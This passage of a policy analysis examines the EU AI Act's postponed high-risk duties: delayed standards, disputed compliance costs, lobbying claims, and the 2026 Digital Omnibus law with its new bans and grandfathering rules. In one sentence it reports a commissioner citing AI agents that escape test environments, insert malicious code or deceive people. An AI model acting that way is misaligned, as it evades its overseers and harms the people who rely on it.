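The first figure overstates progress. The Act does not mandate 45 standards. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, and Kilian and colleagues count about 35 projects that respond to it. The documents already published include technical reports and international standards, which give companies background or methods but no legal certainty. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission had cited none, as the Alliance's secretary general acknowledges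 in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (Toffaletti, 2025) and as the Commission confirmed to the Ombudsman.

The standards bodies' timetable supports the campaigners' case. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the bodies' presentation to member states on 23 September, shows that the deadline for the standards had moved from April 2025 to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. The bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

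In October CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for the standards, adopted emergency measures to finish them by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public consultation could skip the final vote, with comments from the consultation left for the next version. In November the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported that the draft on quality management was open for public consultation until 22 January 2026. Experts were still working through objections to the draft on risk management, and working drafts on bias and data quality were not due until December.

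The figure on authorities, which Toffaletti takes from Commission data, is a weaker reason to postpone. Companies in a country that has not named an authority have none to ask for advice, but they also have none that can fine them. Stieffatre cites a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe that describes a "vicious circle", in which talk of a pause can lead governments to delay naming their authorities.

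### Who was responsible for the delay?

In their letter of 9 July, civil society groups called industry's complaint about missing standards regrettable because they held industry mainly responsible for the delay. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) states that 55% of the 143 standards committee members identified by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, came from business. In its questions to the European Commission (2025), the group included consultancies in the business share and put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%.

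The Commission told the Ombudsman that a survey launched in March 2025 showed the opposite, with civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts making up more than half of the committee. Both figures are uncertain because the Commission has no official statistics, the membership list leaves out professional affiliations, and the survey results are on a platform closed to the public. The Observatory may have identified fewer than half of the experts, since Kilian and colleagues put the total above 300. Although Kilian and colleagues write from within the industry, their account is closer to the Observatory's. They say that large companies dominate the standards committees and that American technology and consulting companies often form the majority of participants.

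The Commission replies that industry's heavy participation is reasonable because standards require technical expertise and companies are their main users. A majority of seats would not prove that industry caused the delay. The standards bodies attribute the delay to the technical difficulty, the search for consensus and the many experts new to drafting. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The Czech confederation's letter shows that companies were disputing the content, and such disputes take time to resolve, but the letter is not evidence of deliberate obstruction.

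Evidence on lobbying is also limited. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that corporate interests accounted for 66% of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023, up from 56% in 2019–22. These figures predate the campaign for a pause, and they measure access rather than influence. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, a 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models.

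### What compliance costs

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations with 5 to 4,000 staff. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff and 10 to 20% of management's time on standards, a heavy burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000.

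Most of these figures are companies' forecasts of their costs under rules that did not yet apply, and the sample includes defence companies, which the Act mostly does not cover. Two of the three authors had ties to the campaign. Kilian, who runs a company that tests AI systems, signed the 3 July letter for the German AI Association, and Jäck works for General Catalyst's policy institute.

The larger problem is that the interviews give the cost of meeting the standards, which companies would still have to pay after a postponement. They do not show how much more a company pays if it has to comply before the standards exist, which is the figure needed to justify a delay.

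ERT's industry statement went further, claiming initial costs of €600,000 for a small or medium-sized company. It cites Kilian and colleagues, but their discussion of costs doesn't include that total. The sums in ERT's footnote come from different companies and add up to about €300,000, excluding management time. ERT also quotes the Commission's original impact assessment, which put initial costs at up to €319,000 and later costs at up to €150,000 a year.

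Small companies may suffer most, since a compliance officer costs a start-up as much as it costs a large manufacturer. But that supports relief for small companies, not for Airbus or TotalEnergies, which both signed the July letter. In his article, Toffaletti asks for a later start only for small and medium-sized companies, while his organisation asks in its letter for a later start for everyone.

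### General-purpose models

The July letter justified a pause for general-purpose models on the grounds that the code of practice had not appeared, although the duties would start on 2 August. The code came out a week later, and Mistral, which had signed the letter, also signed the code. In September Draghi said the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities, and he asked for a pause only on the high-risk rules.

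Companies could still object that 23 days were too few to prepare. But they already had a year's grace period on fines.

A pause would also have been almost impossible to enact in time. The letter came 30 days before the duties started, and even under the urgent procedure, the sustainability postponement had taken more than a month to get from the Commission's proposal to the Parliament's vote. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, had recognised the problem in June and suggested that the Commission could informally agree not to take member states to court for failing to implement the rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). The law would still have bound providers, who would have had only an unwritten promise to rely on.

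### Should the duties have waited?

The standards for high-risk systems were certain to be too late for August 2026, which was the campaigners' best argument. But this did not show that every duty had to be postponed, or how long any delay should last. Companies with experience of similar digital rules told Kilian and colleagues that implementation often took more than 12 months, while the Alliance considered six months after the publication of the standards sufficient.

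A postponement also puts companies that prepared early at a disadvantage. Kilian and colleagues found start-ups that had been adapting to the expected standards since mid-2023, and a delay would have let their slower competitors put off the same expense. Supporters of a pause can argue that early preparation keeps its value under a pure postponement, because the duties still arrive. But the July letter's signatories also wanted to use the two years to simplify the rules, so an early company might have paid to meet requirements that the EU then dropped. People whom the rules protect, such as job applicants screened by hiring software, would also have waited longer for that protection, and the industry's cost figures leave them out.

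There was also disagreement about how to set the new date. The Alliance wanted the duties to start no earlier than August 2027, and only after all the relevant standards, test environments and guidance had been fully operational for six months. A single late standard could then have delayed every duty, and companies that help write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly. Bertuzzi reports the same concern about any postponement. Standerski described two camps, one warning that a conditional date would never arrive, and the other that a fixed delay, such as six months, would leave the EU in the same situation as before. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told IAPP that he could accept a delay, but that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needs to work.

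## The Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to law

*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Virkkunen said on 23 September 2025 that she opposed delaying the AI Act. The Commission was already considering a "stop the clock" mechanism, and on 19 November it proposed one in the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package that also included changes to data protection law. An amended version of the proposal became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

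### A start date that depended on a decision

Campaigners had disagreed over whether a new start date should be fixed or depend on the standards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) combined the two. The Commission would adopt a decision once adequate tools for compliance were available, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The high-risk duties would start six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for embedded ones. Even if the tools were not ready, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

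If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 February 2027, hiring software, a stand-alone system, would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, and an AI safety component in a lift, an embedded system, from 1 February 2028. If the decision had come on 1 October 2027, the six months would have ended on 1 April 2028 and the 12 months on 1 October 2028. Both fall after the long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which would have applied instead. The maker of the hiring software would then have had two months to prepare after the decision. The rules would have applied before the long-stop dates only if the decision came before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems and before 2 August 2027 for embedded ones.

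This design dealt with two objections to a conditional date. The duties could not have been delayed indefinitely, and one late standard would not necessarily have delayed them, because the Commission could have relied on guidelines instead. But companies might have had only six months' notice of their start date, and those that wanted more time would have had a reason to lobby the Commission to delay its decision.

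The Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made the proposal's latest possible start dates fixed. Stand-alone systems got 16 months more than under the original Act, and embedded systems got 12. This gave companies certainty, but it also locked in the longest delay the proposal allowed. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. If they had met that target, the duties for hiring software could have started in the summer of 2027 under the proposed mechanism.

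Fixed dates also don't guarantee providers any time between receiving the tools for compliance and having to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. If the Commission uses all that time, providers of stand-alone systems will have three months to apply the guidance before their duties begin.

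### The deal and the final text

The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 unless a new law entered into force by then. One round of talks collapsed, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

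The final law differs from the proposal on most of the disputed points:

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with long-stop dates | Fixed: 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) and 2 August 2028 (embedded) |
| AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage companies to train staff | Companies must take measures to support staff literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level |
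| Systems in high-risk areas that providers judge not high-risk | No registration | Registration stays, with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems marketed before 2 August 2026 | Six months' grace, to 2 February 2027 | Four months' grace, to 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | Stays directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Moves to the EU's machinery law, which must gain matching AI requirements |
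| AI Office powers over AI systems | Wider supervision, with powers left to a later Commission act | Wider supervision with more exceptions, and powers set out in the law |
| Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Machinery makers had faced overlapping requirements under the AI Act and the machinery law, for example for an AI system that stops a saw when a hand comes near. They will now follow only the machinery law for most purposes. The Commission must add requirements to that law that protect people to a level consistent with the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under the AI Act. But for these and other products with embedded AI, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well, so that the matching AI Act duties no longer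 have to apply.

The AI Office's remit now also covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both. National authorities still supervise a small firm's hiring tool built on another company's model, as well as several sensitive categories, including critical infrastructure and the courts. Within its remit, the office can inspect business premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties until the company complies. The European Commission estimated that the added tasks in its proposal would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. The final law requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to be set in the budget.

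### The bans added in 2026

The original Article 5 had no specific ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The new law bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for activities permitted by national law, such as police investigations and safety testing.

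A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system intended for such material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material with its system and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that it meant the tool for advertising. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator does not break the ban, although the generator's provider may.

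The European Parliament and Council treat the safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The ban on providers does not cover systems that users must significantly modify before they can misuse them. This limit will matter most for open-source models, whose users can retrain them to remove protections. The law does not specify how much retraining counts as significant modification.

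### Two identical hiring tools

The amended Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system marketed before the duties start, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider first marketed that type and model, so later copies are exempt too.

Suppose two companies develop identical hiring tools. The first sells a copy in the EU on 1 December 2027, and the second makes its first sale there on 3 December. The second company must meet the high-risk requirements, while the first can keep selling its tool without meeting them as long as the design stays the same. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer that uses the first company's tool has none of the Act's high-risk duties. Two applicants given identical scores, one by each tool, would have different rights under the AI Act, although equality law, data protection law and the Article 5 bans would protect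 both applicants.

The rule existed in the original Act, but with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. Because the date has moved, a hiring tool first sold in the 16 months after the original cut-off gains an exemption with no end date, rather than just a delay.

Frequent updates may limit the effect, because a provider that rebuilds its model will probably lose the exemption. But this also gives the provider a reason to leave a flawed model alone. If the first company discovers its tool scores women too low, a thorough redesign could trigger all the high-risk duties, while a small correction might not.

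High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. An unchanged system intended for private employers may never have to comply. Lawmakers kept the 2030 date from the original Act.

### Simplification or deregulation?

The Commission presented the Omnibus as simplification, and its critics called it deregulation. A change simplifies the law if it reduces companies' paperwork while keeping people's protection the same, and it deregulates if people lose protection, even temporarily.

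Several changes count as simplification by this test. Bodies that certify both medical devices and AI systems can apply for approval once instead of twice. A deployer that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, can use a shorter form for their technical documentation, but their systems must still meet the same requirements.

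The postponement is deregulation, because job applicants must wait until December 2027 for protections that would have applied from August 2026. The wider grandfathering and the change on AI literacy are also deregulation. The literacy change takes away little, because the original duty was weak and the final text keeps a duty that the Commission wanted to remove.

The change to registration is harder to judge. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk despite working in an area listed in Annex III, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. Without a public entry for the system, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing a wrong decision. The final law keeps the entry but no longer requires a summary of the provider's reasons or a list of the countries where the system is available. Dropping these details saves providers little work and makes doubtful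 decisions harder to spot.

The Omnibus's effect on machinery depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write. If they match the AI Act's, manufacturers will have one law to follow and workers will be as safe as the original Act intended. The Omnibus also adds regulation, most notably through the new bans and the AI Office's powers.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. More companies may handle such data, but they may also find discrimination that they would otherwise miss. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board delivered a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. The final text sets stricter conditions for these additional users than the Commission's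 draft did. Processing must be "strictly necessary" instead of "necessary and proportionate", and the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination.

### The Commission's case and its critics

The European Commission argued that missing standards and authorities would make compliance needlessly expensive, and estimated that its proposal could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal altered neither which systems the Act regulates nor what it requires of them. The requirements did stay mostly the same, but the Commission did not account for the period in which they do not apply. Its better argument is that duties without standards might have produced more cost than protection. But even imperfect compliance would have given people some protection, such as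 records that a court or an authority could examine.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a new law. It said the amendments were technical, helped carry out rules already agreed politically, and involved no options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. This is hard to accept for the postponement, because the alternatives included a grace period on fines, a later start for smaller firms only, and common specifications. Each would have had different consequences for companies and for the people affected.

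The Commission's last call for evidence on the digital package closed on 14 October 2025, five weeks before the proposal, and drew 513 responses. The Commission reported broad support for simpler application of the rules, but disagreement over some individual measures. Consultation can show what companies and campaigners want, but it cannot replace a comparison of the effects of a six-month and a 16-month delay.

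Few were satisfied with the result. Stan reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (July 2026) that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels has only bought time.

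Both sides' complaints can be true. Companies that objected to the high-risk requirements themselves still face nearly all of them, only later. The people those requirements protect have to wait, and some systems will never have to comply. Because postponement alone doesn't give the Act's strongest opponents what they want, they still have reason to ask for more changes.

Members of the Parliament disagreed too. Michael McNamara, its rapporteur on AI, had been open to a short delay. Axel Voss, who had fought for the liability directive, criticised enforcement after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Although he belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission worked too slowly for the technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Other members have proposed adding liability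 provisions to fill gaps in the Act.

### Europe's course since adoption

In the autumn of 2026, Virkkunen defended the AI Act more firmly than she had during the campaign for a pause. At the RAID conference, she called it a strong basis for dealing with AI agents that escape their test environments, insert malicious code or deceive people, and promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. She answered the US government's objection that international regulation would hold back innovation by arguing that innovation depends on trust, and that regulation designed to support innovation builds that trust. According to Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections in November, and Virkkunen said it was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

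Virkkunen's statements about the EU's digital laws as a whole had a different emphasis. According to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published on 4 November, she intends to pursue a thorough "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation, both general and sector-specific. The Commission is also reviewing these laws together in a "Digital Fitness Check". In *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv welcomes the Commission's 2027 work programme as a sign that simplification remains high on the agenda.

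Virkkunen can enforce the rules for the most powerful models and cut paperwork elsewhere without contradiction. Whether to add rules is a harder choice. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, because Europe could suffer economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. The Commission is still proposing other digital laws. On 11 November it presented a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative and addictive design, as Pliauškaitė notes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*.

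The Commission is preparing for the high-risk duties to start on 2 December 2027, and moving that date again would require another law. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out from that date, and asked for volunteers to test it. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027, which leaves more than ten months to finish the template before the duties start.
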